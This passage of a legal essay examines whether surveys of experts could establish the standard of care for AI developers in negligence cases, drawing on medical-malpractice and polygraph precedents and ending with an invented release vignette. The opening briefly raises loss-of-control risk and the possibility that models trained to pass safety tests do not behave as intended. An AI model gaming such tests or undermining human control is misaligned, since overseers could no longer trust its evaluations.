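The methods are especially immature for loss-of-control risk, the danger that people will lose control of powerful AI systems. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, thinks much of the current talk about auditing and verification is premature because the companies' claims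 about this risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate and publish the underlying evidence.

If she is right, two experts who both ticked "strongly agree" for third-party audits in 2023 could have meant very different things when the danger is loss of control. One might think that an audit is worth having because it would reveal some faults and show whether the developer ran the tests it said it ran, which is a logical opinion. The other might think that a good audit would prove the model safe, which conflicts with what is known about the tests and could fail the second stage in *Khoo v Gunapathy*.

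Cotra thinks companies should manage the risk as well as they can, slow down where necessary and produce far more evidence, which is nearly the opposite of arguing that immature methods excuse a developer from testing at all. A court could accept her view and still find for the developer on causation, because it is difficult to prove that an unreliable test would have revealed the fault. Her argument is also limited to loss of control. It is much easier to check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a known poison, and a developer that skipped that check could not defend itself by citing uncertainty about loss of control.

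The same difficulty has arisen with new medical treatments. The doctors in *Khoo v Gunapathy* used radiosurgery, a single high dose of precisely aimed radiation, in January 1997, soon after their hospital acquired the machine. Its instructions did not mention the patient's type of tumour, and the trial judge described radiosurgery at the time as very much a free-for-all. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether the doctors' experts had reasoned logically from what was known. It did not treat the lack of guidelines as proof of negligence or as an excuse.

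The health ministry commissioned a review of the first 400 cases, and guidelines followed in 1998. They sorted tumours into three groups: those for which radiosurgery was well accepted, those for which it was less suitable but had some scientific support, and those for which it was unproven and doctors should use it only in extenuating circumstances. The 2023 survey did not distinguish in this way between tests that work well and tests that are still experimental.

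When methods are unsettled, a profession can also split into groups too small to satisfy some legal rules. Suppose 100 experts are divided equally by which of ten ways of testing for loss-of-control risk they prefer, and a developer uses one of the ten. In England, the method's ten supporters could be a responsible body if their reasons are sound. In Pennsylvania, a jury might think ten too few. In Australia, it seems the developer could not show wide acceptance, whichever method it chose. But an expert who prefers one method may regard several of the others as competent. If 70 of the 100 would accept the developer's method, the developer has a good defence in all three places, but a survey that asked only which method each expert preferred would miss that acceptance.

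## How have courts treated surveys of experts in other fields?

Lawyers tried to prove expert opinion with surveys long before anyone surveyed AI researchers about red teaming. Doctors have filled out questionnaires judging the care given in real malpractice cases, and American judges have weighed rival surveys of scientists about lie detectors. The doctors' surveys suited a negligence claim much better than any of the AI surveys do, but the lie detector surveys show more about how judges evaluate a questionnaire.

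### Asking doctors about a real case

Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005) explain in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care in Alleged Cases of Malpractice* why a court might want a survey as well as the witnesses each side hires. Lawyers may interview several doctors before finding one whose testimony suits them, and then they coach that doctor. Even an honest witness may not know how colleagues practise. In earlier research, 64 per cent of community physicians with unorthodox views believed their views were mainstream.

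In that earlier research, conducted in Iowa, researchers presented randomly chosen doctors with three closed malpractice cases, three altered versions of them and one active case. Each doctor read a short description of the case and key quotations from the expert witnesses on both sides, then said whether the patient should have seen a specialist. Of 350 primary care doctors, 63 per cent replied, as did 51 per cent of 216 specialists. The response rate in the active case was 71 per cent, and respondents were willing to criticise the defendant.

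In every case, at least 65 per cent of the primary care doctors disagreed with one of the expert witnesses. A high figure is partly to be expected, because if two experts contradict each other and every doctor sides with one of them, at least half the doctors must disagree with one of the experts. Still, a jury that hears one expert from each side could easily think the profession is evenly split when opinion is two to one.

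In the three closed cases, 47, 78 and 88 per cent of the primary care doctors would have decided differently from the defendant. Yet Graber and colleagues report that in each of the four real cases, between 37 and 62 per cent of respondents considered the care reasonable. If both sets of figures describe the same doctors, at least a quarter of them considered the defendant's care reasonable in the 88 per cent case even though they would have decided differently. Similarly, an AI expert who would always commission an outside red team might still consider it reasonable for a developer not to.

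The researchers also tested for hindsight bias. Changing the patient's symptoms altered the answers substantially, but changing what happened to the patient afterwards hardly affected them.

Graber and colleagues then used the method in an ongoing lawsuit. A claimant's lawyer, who had read about the method in a trade journal, paid for the survey. The case concerned a 35-year-old woman who had entered hospital with severe abdominal pain and died of a perforated ulcer. Two doctors summarised her records, leaving out her death and the autopsy. The researchers sent the summary to 16 academic family doctors and to 20 community doctors picked at random from a list of 234 of the defendant's peers. All 16 academics replied, as did 18 of the 20 community doctors, who received $50 each.

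All of the academics and 16 of the 18 community doctors (89 per cent) judged the care below standard. Every respondent said they would have ordered a CT scan or a surgical consultation, and the defendant had ordered neither. The survey therefore covered both what peers say they do and what they consider incompetent, while the AI surveys covered neither.

It also gave some insight into the two doctors who disagreed, because respondents had to list possible diagnoses. One suspected a bowel condition and showed no concern about a perforation. The other rated the care excellent and would have brought in a psychiatrist to manage the patient's pain. A judge applying the Bolitho qualification could ask whether these views made sense for a patient with her symptoms.

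Eighteen community doctors is a small sample, though. If they were chosen at random from a large profession, 16 of the 18 condemning the care would be compatible with about 65 to 99 per cent of their peers doing so. Under the Bolam test, the defendant could still argue that a responsible minority accepted the care.

The claimant's lawyer sent the results to the defence. At the first hearing, the defence lawyers said they wanted to mediate a settlement. Defendants rarely do this so early, and the claimant's lawyer gave the survey some of the credit, although the medical records may have been alarming enough by themselves. Because the survey was used in negotiation rather than at trial, the case did not establish whether a court would have let a jury hear it. Graber and colleagues called the legal status of such surveys unresolved. They recommended using surveys to support or challenge expert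 witnesses, but thought surveys could not yet replace those witnesses.

### The lie detector and general acceptance

The polygraph, or lie detector, records changes in sweating, blood pressure and breathing while an examiner asks questions. American law's general acceptance test comes from a case about an early version of it, *Frye v. United States* (1923). A man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a blood pressure test of truthfulness. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal court upheld that decision because the relevant scientists did not yet generally accept the technique.

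Hyatt (1998), in *Developments in the Law of Scientific Evidence*, explains that this test spared judges from evaluating the science themselves. One Michigan court described the experts who study a procedure as "a kind of technical jury", and a survey seems an obvious way to find out whether those experts accept the procedure.

The US Supreme Court changed the federal test for admitting scientific evidence in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and judges must now decide for themselves whether the evidence is reliable. They consider whether researchers have tested the method and published the results for peer review, its error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. General acceptance is only one factor, so even a perfect survey of experts would not settle whether a federal court should admit the evidence.

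The usual polygraph method, the control question test, compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with reactions to vague questions about past misdeeds. In theory, a liar reacts more strongly to the questions about the crime and an honest person to the vague ones. Supporters and critics of the method both surveyed the Society for Psychophysiological Research, whose members study how mind and body interact. The Gallup Organization polled them in 1982, and Susan Amato repeated its question for a master's thesis about a decade later. William Iacono and David Lykken, two prominent critics, then ran the surveys reported in *The validity of the Lie detector* (1997) and summarised in Iacono (2001), *Forensic "Lie Detection"*. Their second survey went to fellows of the American Psychological Association's general psychology division.

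| Survey | Who answered | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 137 members of the Society, by telephone | Which of four statements best describes polygraph interpretation by trained examiners? | About 61% chose "a useful diagnostic tool when considered with other available information" |
| Amato | 136 of 450 members contacted (30%) | The same question | About 61% gave the same answer |
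| Iacono and Lykken, first survey | 91% of the members surveyed | Is the control question test scientifically sound? Should courts admit polygraph evidence? | About a third said it was sound; about a quarter would admit it |
| Iacono and Lykken, second survey | 74% of the psychology fellows surveyed | The same questions | Very similar |

According to Raskin (2014), a later survey by Charles Honts and colleagues found favourable attitudes toward the polygraph in both the Society and an association of psychologists and lawyers. Raskin, one of the polygraph's leading advocates, wrote his statement, *Declaration of Polygraph Expert Dr. David C. Raskin*, for a criminal case.

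The same scientist could have given all the answers in the table, even though they look contradictory. Someone might think the polygraph helps detectives decide which suspect to investigate, but doubt the theory behind it and want to keep it out of court.

Amato's response rate was also so low that both results could be true. Between 18 and 88 per cent of the 450 people she approached may have considered the polygraph useful, depending on the views of those who did not reply. The same calculation for Iacono and Lykken's first survey gives a range of about 30 to 39 per cent who considered the test sound, so their figure is a much more reliable guide to the views of the people they approached.

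### What the judges made of the surveys

In 1995, police in California stopped a van that Frank Cordoba was driving and found 300 kilograms of cocaine. Cordoba said he had not known about the cocaine, and he had passed a private polygraph test. His lawyers offered the test as evidence, along with three surveys to show that scientists accepted the technique: the two using Gallup's question and a repeat by Gallup in 1993.

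In *United States v. Cordoba*, the trial judge, Taylor (1998), found the surveys "of little value". They had sampled only a small part of the relevant scientific community. More importantly, the respondents had called the polygraph useful, a much weaker claim than that a court should rely on it to decide the central issue in a trial. Taylor thought the wording was so general that respondents could interpret "useful" and "other available information" however they liked, so it was no surprise that most chose that answer.

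In reply, the defence had a reasonable argument that "useful when considered with other available information" describes a juror's task quite well, since jurors always consider each piece of evidence together with the rest. But the next stronger of the four options called the polygraph reliable enough to be the "sole determinant", and only about 1 per cent chose it. The surveys offered nothing in between, such as "reliable enough for a jury to hear", and Taylor would not assume that the 62 per cent who called the polygraph useful would have agreed with that statement.

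The appeal court upheld the decision. Brunetti (1999), in *United States of America v. Frank Javier Cordoba*, treated the surveys' wording as a more important defect than their small samples. The opinion also cites a case where a polygraph expert had conceded that psychiatrists, neuroscientists and doctors belong to the relevant community to some degree, so polling one society might not be enough. The appeal court considered only whether Taylor had abused his discretion, so another trial judge could have given the surveys more weight. An Arizona judge had admitted polygraph evidence in 1995, in a case where the government did not contest the main expert's claims about error rates.

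Both courts examined the unfavourable surveys much less closely. Taylor cited two of them from an earlier Connecticut judgment. According to one, only 36 per cent of the relevant community thought the method scientifically sound. *The Scientific Validity of Polygraph*, an online forum discussion, gives the same figure for Iacono and Lykken's survey of the Society. Cordoba objected that the Connecticut court had cited only an expert's testimony about the studies, not the studies themselves. The appeal court saw no problem, because Taylor had used them only as a sign that the subject was controversial.

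This difference in treatment follows from the legal test. Cordoba had to show that scientists accepted the technique, whereas the government only needed to show that they disagreed about it. Saxe and Ben-Shakhar, who are critics of the polygraph, call the case for it a "strongly held minority position" in *Admissability of Polygraph Tests*. Such a minority cannot establish general acceptance, but under the Bolam test a minority of the same size and standing might be enough to protect a doctor, or an AI developer if English courts applied the test to one.

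General acceptance could come up in an AI case when a party offers the results of a test. Suppose a developer offers its own dangerous capability evaluation as evidence that its model could not have helped a criminal make a nerve agent. The claimant objects that such evaluations are unreliable, and the developer's lawyer replies that 50 of 51 experts endorsed them in 2023. Using Taylor's reasoning, the claimant can answer that those experts said developers should run the evaluations, not that a good result proves a model safe. The experts might well consider an evaluation useful for finding some dangers but poor at ruling them out.

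### The cover letter that mentioned court

Raskin argues that Iacono and Lykken's survey of the Society is too flawed to use for any purpose. He first objects that its cover letter presented the survey as a question of whether courts should admit polygraph evidence. He says this asked scientists for a political and legal judgment that few of them had the background to make. Amato had instead presented her survey as a question of whether the Society should adopt a scientific policy on the polygraph's validity.

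The complaint has some force against the question about scientific soundness, because a psychologist who thinks the answer could affect criminal trials may demand stronger proof than one advising a learned society. It has hardly any force against the question about admitting the evidence, which nobody could ask without mentioning courts. Taylor had also discounted the favourable surveys because they did not ask about courtroom use. Researchers who mention courts risk influencing the answers, but if they leave courts out, a judge may decide that the answers don't apply there.

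Raskin's other complaints show what lawyers can learn from a survey's records. In two lawsuits in the 1990s, the opposing side obtained information that Iacono and Lykken had not published. Their average respondent had encountered only about three papers or talks on the validity of the control question test. In Amato's survey, 83 per cent of those who called themselves highly informed thought the polygraph useful, whereas Iacono reports that better-informed respondents to his surveys were about as negative as the others. But the two teams defined "highly informed" differently. Amato required at least five on a seven-point scale, while Iacono and Lykken required four.

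Iacono and Lykken had also left Raskin, Honts and a third supporter of the polygraph off their list. Three additional favourable answers would hardly have changed the result, but the omission meant that the sample was not random, although they had called it random in one publication. Raskin adds that they refused to give Amato and Honts free access to their data, although Amato and Honts sent them their own within two weeks of being asked. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute. Iacono criticises the rival surveys partly because neither had appeared in a scientific journal.

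### Can a witness tell the jury what colleagues think?

A party that wants to use a survey also has to deal with the rule against hearsay, because survey answers are statements made outside the courtroom. Courts traditionally exclude such statements when a party offers them to prove that they are true, because the other side cannot question the people who made them.

American courts have accepted surveys for decades, particularly surveys of the public. The American Society of Trial Consultants quotes a 1963 decision involving the lighter manufacturer Zippo, in which the court wrote that hearsay "should not bar the admission of properly conducted public opinion surveys". The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which the National Academies and the Federal Judicial Center publish, includes a chapter on surveys, *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025).

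A party often needs to prove what the public believes, and a survey can be evidence of that belief. A lawyer could make the same argument for a survey of AI experts when the legal test depends on what peers accept. The survey would be evidence that experts hold an opinion, whether or not the opinion is correct. If the lawyer used the same survey to prove that outside red teams find dangerous faults, the answers would matter only if they were true, and the hearsay objection would be much stronger.

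The Florida Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning in a medical case. Beth Linn had sued a urologist, Basil Fossum, for failing to diagnose an injury to the tube between her kidney and bladder. Fossum's expert witness, Dana Weaver-Osterholtz, said before the trial that she would have inserted two stents to drain the urine. But she had described the case to ten other urologists, five in private practice and five in a university department, and they all thought that Fossum's decision to wait met the standard of care. She told the jury about these consultations and testified that Fossum had met the standard. The jury found for Fossum, and the Florida First District Court of Appeal (2004) upheld the verdict.

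Weaver-Osterholtz had kept her own preference separate from what the profession accepts, as a good expert should. However, in *Linn v. Fossum*, the Florida Supreme Court overturned the appeal court's decision (Pariente, 2006). It held that experts questioned by their own side may not tell the jury that they relied on consultations with colleagues. The patient's lawyers could not cross-examine the other urologists, and the judge could not check whether they were qualified or had received all the facts. Pariente also feared that trials would become "a battle over how many other experts were consulted". American Medical News (2006) quotes the court's remark that Florida law does not let experts "conduct a survey of a myriad of other experts".

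Day on Torts' *Important Decision on Expert Witnesses* quotes a dissenting judge, who replied that Florida defines the standard of care by what similar providers recognise as acceptable, so an expert has to talk to them to find out. The dissent is right about what the expert needs to know, but the absent urologists still could not be questioned.

A formal survey would avoid some of the court's objections. Pariente wrote that the colleagues' opinions were neither recorded nor verifiable. The doctors in the survey by Graber et al. all read the same summary and gave written answers that anyone can count. But the defence could not have cross-examined those doctors either, and the court's remark about surveying other experts seems broad enough to cover them. The ruling binds only Florida's courts, so judges elsewhere could take the dissent's view.

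In a federal court, a party would probably present a survey through an expert witness. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge must be satisfied that the witness is qualified and that the testimony has a reliable basis. The party therefore needs a witness, most obviously one of the survey's authors, who can explain how the researchers chose the respondents, worded the questions and analysed the answers, and defend those choices under cross-examination.

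Rule 703 lets experts rely on inadmissible material if others in their field would reasonably rely on material of that type. But since 2000, the side that calls the expert may disclose that material to the jury only if its value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs its prejudicial effect. An expert on AI safety might therefore rely on the 2023 survey to testify that competent developers use outside red teams, but not be allowed to tell the jury that 50 of 51 respondents favoured this practice.

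Lawyers may also be able to use published research in court in another way. The Florida Bar explains that the federal rules make an exception to the hearsay rule for some statements in medical literature and other "learned treatises", while Florida's evidence code does not. In Florida, lawyers may still use authoritative literature to cross-examine an expert. If a developer's expert witness claimed that nobody in the field saw a need for outside testing, the claimant's lawyer could try to question the expert about the 2023 survey, if the expert or the judge accepted it as authoritative.

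### What this would mean for the AI surveys

In one respect, the AI surveys are better evidence than a survey commissioned for a trial. In *Cordoba*, Judge Goodwin objected in a separate opinion that a defendant could keep taking private polygraph tests until he passed one, and then show the court only that result. A litigant could likewise pay for three surveys and disclose only the most helpful. This objection does not apply to the 2023 researchers, who had no lawsuit in mind and registered their plan in advance.

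Cross-examination is a greater difficulty. In a survey of shoppers, a respondent's identity rarely matters, because nobody expects shoppers to defend their impressions. A lawyer would want to question the one expert who disagreed with external red teaming in 2023, but the researchers promised anonymity and kept names apart from answers, so even a court order might not reveal the expert's identity.

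A court order might produce the withheld data on respondents' sectors, but it could not show how many of the 2023 respondents had ever helped decide on a release, because the researchers never collected that information. Lawyers in the polygraph cases could find out how little the respondents had read only because Iacono and Lykken had asked them.

Anonymity may also have made some lab employees more willing to say what their employers should do. A lawyer who needs a respondent's reasons could call one of the 33 who agreed to be named, but that witness would speak only for themselves.

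English civil courts, by contrast, do not exclude evidence just because it is hearsay, so the judge would probably focus on how much weight the survey deserved. One factor is whether the party relying on the survey could reasonably have called the respondents as witnesses. When opinions on a subject vary, an expert's report must also summarise the range of opinion and give reasons for the expert's own view, and a survey could help with that summary. A claimant's expert who cited the 92 per cent support for staged release, for example, should add that nearly half of the supporters agreed only "somewhat".

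The judge would then turn to the experts in the courtroom, who can answer questions about the particular release, as the 51 respondents cannot.

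## What would a survey fit for use in court look like?

The *Reference Guide on Survey Research*, written by Diamond and colleagues for American federal judges, ends with eight factors that bear on whether to admit a survey and how much weight to give it. The most important here are the right population, a representative sample, clear and non-leading questions, controls, and full disclosure. A survey of scientific experts must also question a representative group of recognised experts about the issue in dispute.

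### How the 2023 survey scores

| Criterion | What the researchers did in 2023 | Score for a negligence case |
|---|---|---|
| Right population | Chose experts on AI safety and governance, whether or not they had any say over releases | Poor |
| Representative sample | Picked 92 people by judgment, of whom 51 answered | Fair for the 92, poor for the profession |
| Clear, non-leading questions | Put 50 recommendations to respondents without defining terms such as "powerful models" | Poor |
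| Controls | Gave everyone the same wording, with no contrary statements | None |
| Full disclosure | Published the questionnaire, plan, code and ratings, and listed the survey's limits | Good |

The low scores mostly reflect the survey's purpose. Diamond and colleagues note that surveys conducted outside litigation are less likely to favour one party, but may have irrelevant questions or the wrong respondents.

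A control is a comparison that shows how much of a result comes from what is being tested. A survey that only describes opinion often doesn't need one, unless it asks people whether they agree or disagree with statements. Agreement bias, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, has inflated results by about 10 per cent across a number of studies. Researchers can correct for it only by using controls or by including statements on both sides of the issue.

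### Whom to ask

In one lawsuit over software for handling digital evidence, the relevant population was people in law enforcement who might buy the software. The survey instead covered people who used photographs in their police work and had no influence over whether to buy it. In a dispute about a launch, a safety researcher who has never influenced a launch date is in much the same position as those respondents.

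A better survey would define its population by role, for example as everyone who, in the two years before the disputed release, decided or formally advised on whether a frontier developer should release a model. The researchers could find these people with a screening question that lists several kinds of decision, such as hiring, publishing research and releasing models, so that respondents can't tell which one qualifies them. They should also record each respondent's country, in case an Australian court needs the answers.

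Inviting too many people does less harm than inviting too few, provided the researchers can pick out the relevant group afterwards. Recording respondents' experience can also strengthen the result. In *People v. Williams* (2006), a New York court let an expert on eyewitness memory testify, partly because a published survey showed that specialists accepted the findings. The survey had recorded how much its respondents had published, and their output suggested that they were leading researchers.

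If only a few hundred people hold the role, the researchers can invite all of them. Suppose there are 150 and 90 answer. The usual margin of error for 90 answers is about 10 percentage points either way, but it falls to about 6.5 because the 90 are 60% of the population. This calculation assumes that the other 60 people's reasons for not answering are unrelated to their opinions.

### Describing the case

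Graber and colleagues provide a model for the vignette, the short description of the case that respondents judge. Two doctors separately summarised the records of a woman who had died and reconciled their summaries, and two more checked whether the result was clear and complete enough to judge her care. Respondents had to suggest diagnoses and tests from her admission details before they read how her condition developed in hospital.

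For an AI case, one expert from each side could draft the summary from the developer's documents. It should contain what the developer knew on the day of the release, including what the missing precaution would have cost and how long it would have taken, and leave out the accident. Hiding the developer's identity would be harder, because people in the field may recognise a famous model from its release date alone. The researchers could ask at the end whether respondents recognised the case, and report separately the answers of those who did.

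Graber and colleagues warn that surveys are difficult to use when the parties dispute the facts. If the developer says its staff tested long conversations and the claimant denies it, the researchers would need a vignette for each account, and the court would use the answers to the vignette that matched the account it believed.

### Asking the questions

The survey would need separate questions about what companies do, what the respondent would have done and what a competent developer may do. The distinction matters to physicians. *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) reports on a focus group of 13 physicians and seven lawyers, in which the physicians wanted courts to judge them by what doctors customarily do instead of by what a reasonable doctor would have done.

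The question about the respondent's own choice is meant to counter leniency. Graber and colleagues thought doctors might go easy on a colleague when rating the care, but would be unlikely to make themselves look bad by claiming that they would have made the same mistake. AI experts, though, might describe themselves as more careful than they are, and their answers about past releases would provide a check on this.

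A random half of the respondents should answer whether the release "fell below" competent practice, and the other half whether a competent developer "could properly" have made it. A large gap between the two groups' answers would show that the wording was producing much of the result. All respondents could then judge a second case that is identical except that the developer did use an outside red team. Those who condemn that release too must object to something other than the missing red team.

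A judge also needs the respondents' reasons in their own words. Diamond and colleagues caution that people can justify an answer without knowing what led them to it. This is a smaller problem under the Bolitho qualification, because the judge examines whether the reasoning is sound, not whether it led to the answer. The researchers should disclose the full text of the responses as well as their own tally. In a case about orange juice advertising, one side's expert read the written answers as showing that 43 per cent of respondents thought the juice was fresh-squeezed. The court counted the answers itself and found no more than 15 per cent.

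Respondents should not know which side is paying. One court excluded a survey that opened by asking prison administrators to help defend the New York prison service. Lawyers can help choose relevant questions, but they should not contact respondents or count the answers. The invitation to the Iowa doctors came on the state medical society's letterhead. AI developers have no equivalent body, so a university might have to send their invitation.

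Finally, the researchers should publicly register the population, the vignette, the main question and the analysis before they send any invitations. American litigants usually wait for the results before deciding whether their expert will testify, but a public register would at least show that an abandoned survey had existed. The researchers could also show the plan to the judge and the other side. In a dispute between two drug companies, Judge William Conner invited both to submit their survey plans, and the claimant changed its plan on his advice. Such early agreement is rare, partly because a party that has disclosed its plan cannot quietly drop an unfavourable result.

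### A worked vignette

The following case is invented, as are all its figures.

> It is 16 March 2026. A company that trains general-purpose AI models is about to release a new chatbot to its 20 million users. The model is more capable than the company's last one and about as capable as two models that rivals already sell. Twelve employees, including specialists in cybersecurity, biology and mental health, have spent five weeks trying to make the model behave harmfully. They found 14 serious faults, and engineers believe they have fixed them all. One fault was that the model sometimes ignored its safety rules, but only in conversations of more than 100 messages. This happened in three of 200 test conversations before the fix and in none of 200 afterwards. Nobody outside the company has tested the model. Two experienced firms are available to test it for three weeks, which would cost $400,000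 and delay the release by four weeks. One tester has asked for this, but the head of safety considers the internal work sufficient. The company releases the model to all users that day. It will monitor conversations for signs of harm and can withdraw the model within an hour. **Question 1.** Think of the last model release you took part in at your organisation before 16 March 2026. Did the organisation have outsiders try to make the model behave harmfully before release? (Yes, for a week or more / Yes, for less than a week / No / I don't know / I am not free to say) **Question 2.** If the decision had been yours, what would you have done on 16 March? (Released the model to all users / Released it to a small group first / Delayed it for an outside red team / Something else / I don't know) **Question 3, version A.** Did releasing the model without an outside red team fall below what a competent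 developer could properly do at that date? (Yes / No / I cannot say) **Question 3, version B.** Could a competent developer properly have released the model without an outside red team at that date? (Yes / No / I cannot say) **Question 4.** Please give your main reasons for your answer to Question 3, and name any fact that would change it.

The survey would offer "I cannot say" as an answer. Explicitly offering such an option commonly increases the share of people who choose it by 20 to 25 per cent, according to Diamond and colleagues. Some respondents may choose it to avoid thinking, but without it people with no opinion would have to pick a side.

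### How two courts might read the answers

Suppose 90 of 150 eligible people at ten companies answer. These results are invented too.

| Subject | Invented result | English test (Bolam and Bolitho) | American reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Six of the ten companies had used outside testers | Matters little | Shows that outside testing was feasible |
| Own choice | 58 would have delayed, 10 would have started with a small group, 18 would have released to all, 4 don't know | Matters little, since an expert can accept a choice they would not make | Helps the claimant |
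| Competence | 48 condemn the release, 33 accept it, 9 cannot say | The 33 are probably a large enough body | Helps the claimant, but does not bind the jury |
| Reasons of the 33 | 21 trust the internal tests, 8 say rivals did the same, 4 give none | May decide the case | Help the jury to weigh the risk against the cost |

The wording makes little difference. Of the 45 people who received version A, 26 condemned the first release, compared with 22 of the 45 who received version B, and chance could easily produce that gap. Only seven of the 90 condemned the second case, in which the developer did use an outside red team, so at least 41 of the 48 who condemned the first release must have objected to the lack of an outside red team.

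If an English court applied the Bolam test, the developer would begin in a strong position, because 22 per cent of the whole group accepted the release even if all 60 people who did not reply are counted as condemning it. The claimant would have to attack the supporters' reasons. The eight who only pointed to rivals had not weighed any risk. The 21 who trusted the internal tests had a better argument, but after no failures in 200 conversations, the true failure rate could still be about 1.5 per cent, the rate the testers saw before the fix. If the developer's expert witness had no answer to this, the judge might decide that the opinion supporting the release did not withstand logical analysis.

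An American jury applying ordinary reasonable care could decide, without finding a flaw in anyone's logic, that four weeks and $400,000 was little to spend on protecting 20 million users. The 68 experts who would have been more cautious would support that view. But the claimant's lawyer should not say that most of the profession condemned the release, because the true share could be anywhere from 32 to 72 per cent, depending on the views of the people who did not reply.

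Even if the figures were reversed and most experts accepted the release, the developer could still be found liable, because a jury could decide, as the court did in *The T.J. Hooper*, that the whole industry had been too slow to adopt precautions.

### Why it would be hard to do

With so few eligible people, even ordinary precautions are difficult. Researchers usually test a questionnaire on 25 to 75 people, which could use up half the population. They could instead test it by interviewing people who have recently left such jobs. Diamond and colleagues think a side that distrusts a survey should generally run its own and leave the original respondents alone. But in this field, the second survey would go to the same people, who would already have judged the case once.

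Many respondents work for the defendant or its rivals. The researchers should report the defendant's staff separately, since they are judging their own employer. Employees of rival companies have mixed motives, because condemning the defendant's release hurts a competitor but also raises the standard their own company must meet. The researchers should also measure how common a practice is by counting companies rather than respondents. If 40 of the 90 respondents worked at one company that always used outside testers, counting respondents would make that company's practice look like the custom of nearly half the industry.

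Confidentiality agreements would mostly affect the question about practice. Companies that test thoroughly have more reason to let their staff answer it, so the answers would probably make the industry look more careful than it is. Published system cards could fill some of the gaps. Anonymity is also hard to protect, because someone who knew a respondent's employer, job and country could often work out the name. The researchers could remove some of these details and let only the opposing side's expert see the rest. They could not promise complete secrecy, because American law recognises no privilege between researchers and respondents. However, courts have often refused to order the release of names.

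Respondents may also judge an old release by newer standards. Participants in the 2023 workshop run by Schuett and colleagues named the speed of the field as an obstacle to agreeing on best practices. A lawsuit over a release in March 2026 might not reach the survey stage until 2028. The vignette can specify the date, but it can't make respondents forget two years of accidents and better tests. Hindsight hardly affected the Iowa doctors' judgments when researchers changed the patient's outcome, but those doctors did not have to ignore later changes in medical practice.

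### A yearly survey or one made for the lawsuit

An annual survey would avoid much of this. Experts would judge typical releases before anyone knew which would cause harm, and a court could look up the answers from the year in question. No litigant would have chosen the questions. But a standard case would rarely match the facts of a lawsuit, so a developer could always point to a difference. The respondents would also know that courts might use their answers, and the same few hundred people would answer every year. Many survey experts now exclude anyone who has completed a similar survey before, which would rule out almost everyone in this field.

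A survey commissioned for the lawsuit could describe the actual release, but it would come late, and one of the parties would usually be paying for it. Respondents' fees might be modest by the standards of litigation. Graber and colleagues paid their respondents $50 each, or $900 in total, when expert witnesses often charged $300 or more an hour. Senior staff at AI companies would probably expect more than $50.

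Researchers could make the yearly survey fit more cases by borrowing from conjoint analysis, which parties in patent cases use to estimate the value of one feature of a product. Respondents choose between products whose features vary at random, and a statistical model estimates how much each feature matters. A yearly AI survey could vary the length of internal testing, the use of outside testers, the model's abilities and the cost of delay, and ask each time whether a competent developer could release the model. A court could then estimate what experts would have said about a combination of these factors close to the facts of its case.

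The parties would argue over which features to include, because leaving out an important one exaggerates the importance of the others. In a case against Honda, the trial judge rejected a conjoint survey that had reduced a car's 33 features to four. The appeal court held that the omissions affected the survey's weight, not its admissibility.

The yearly survey seems the better investment, supplemented by a commissioned one when a case depends on unusual facts. If the two produced very different results for similar releases, the party that paid for the second would have to explain why.

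### What a Delphi panel would add

A Delphi study is attractive to a court because it exposes the experts' reasons to criticism between rounds, whereas an ordinary survey only records them. An expert who accepted the release in the worked vignette because of the 200 clean conversations would learn in the second round that this number proves little, and would have to find a better argument or change their answer.

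The same process conflicts with a basic rule of survey research, that respondents should answer independently. One court rejected a survey partly because people waiting for their interviews had overheard earlier ones. A Delphi panel deliberately lets its members learn each other's views. If 33 members accepted the release in the first round and only 12 in the third, the claimant would say that good arguments had persuaded the other 21. The developer would say that they had grown tired of being outnumbered, or had left the panel, as more than a fifth of the experts did during the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks.

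Pressure to agree with the majority matters most under the Bolam test, which protects minority professional opinion. Researchers could reduce the problem by counting opinions in the first round, before respondents have seen what the others think. They would use later rounds only to collect and test reasons, and ask everyone who changed sides to explain why. A judge could then give little weight to a change explained by "I defer to the majority", and much more to one made because the respondent had missed a fact in the vignette.
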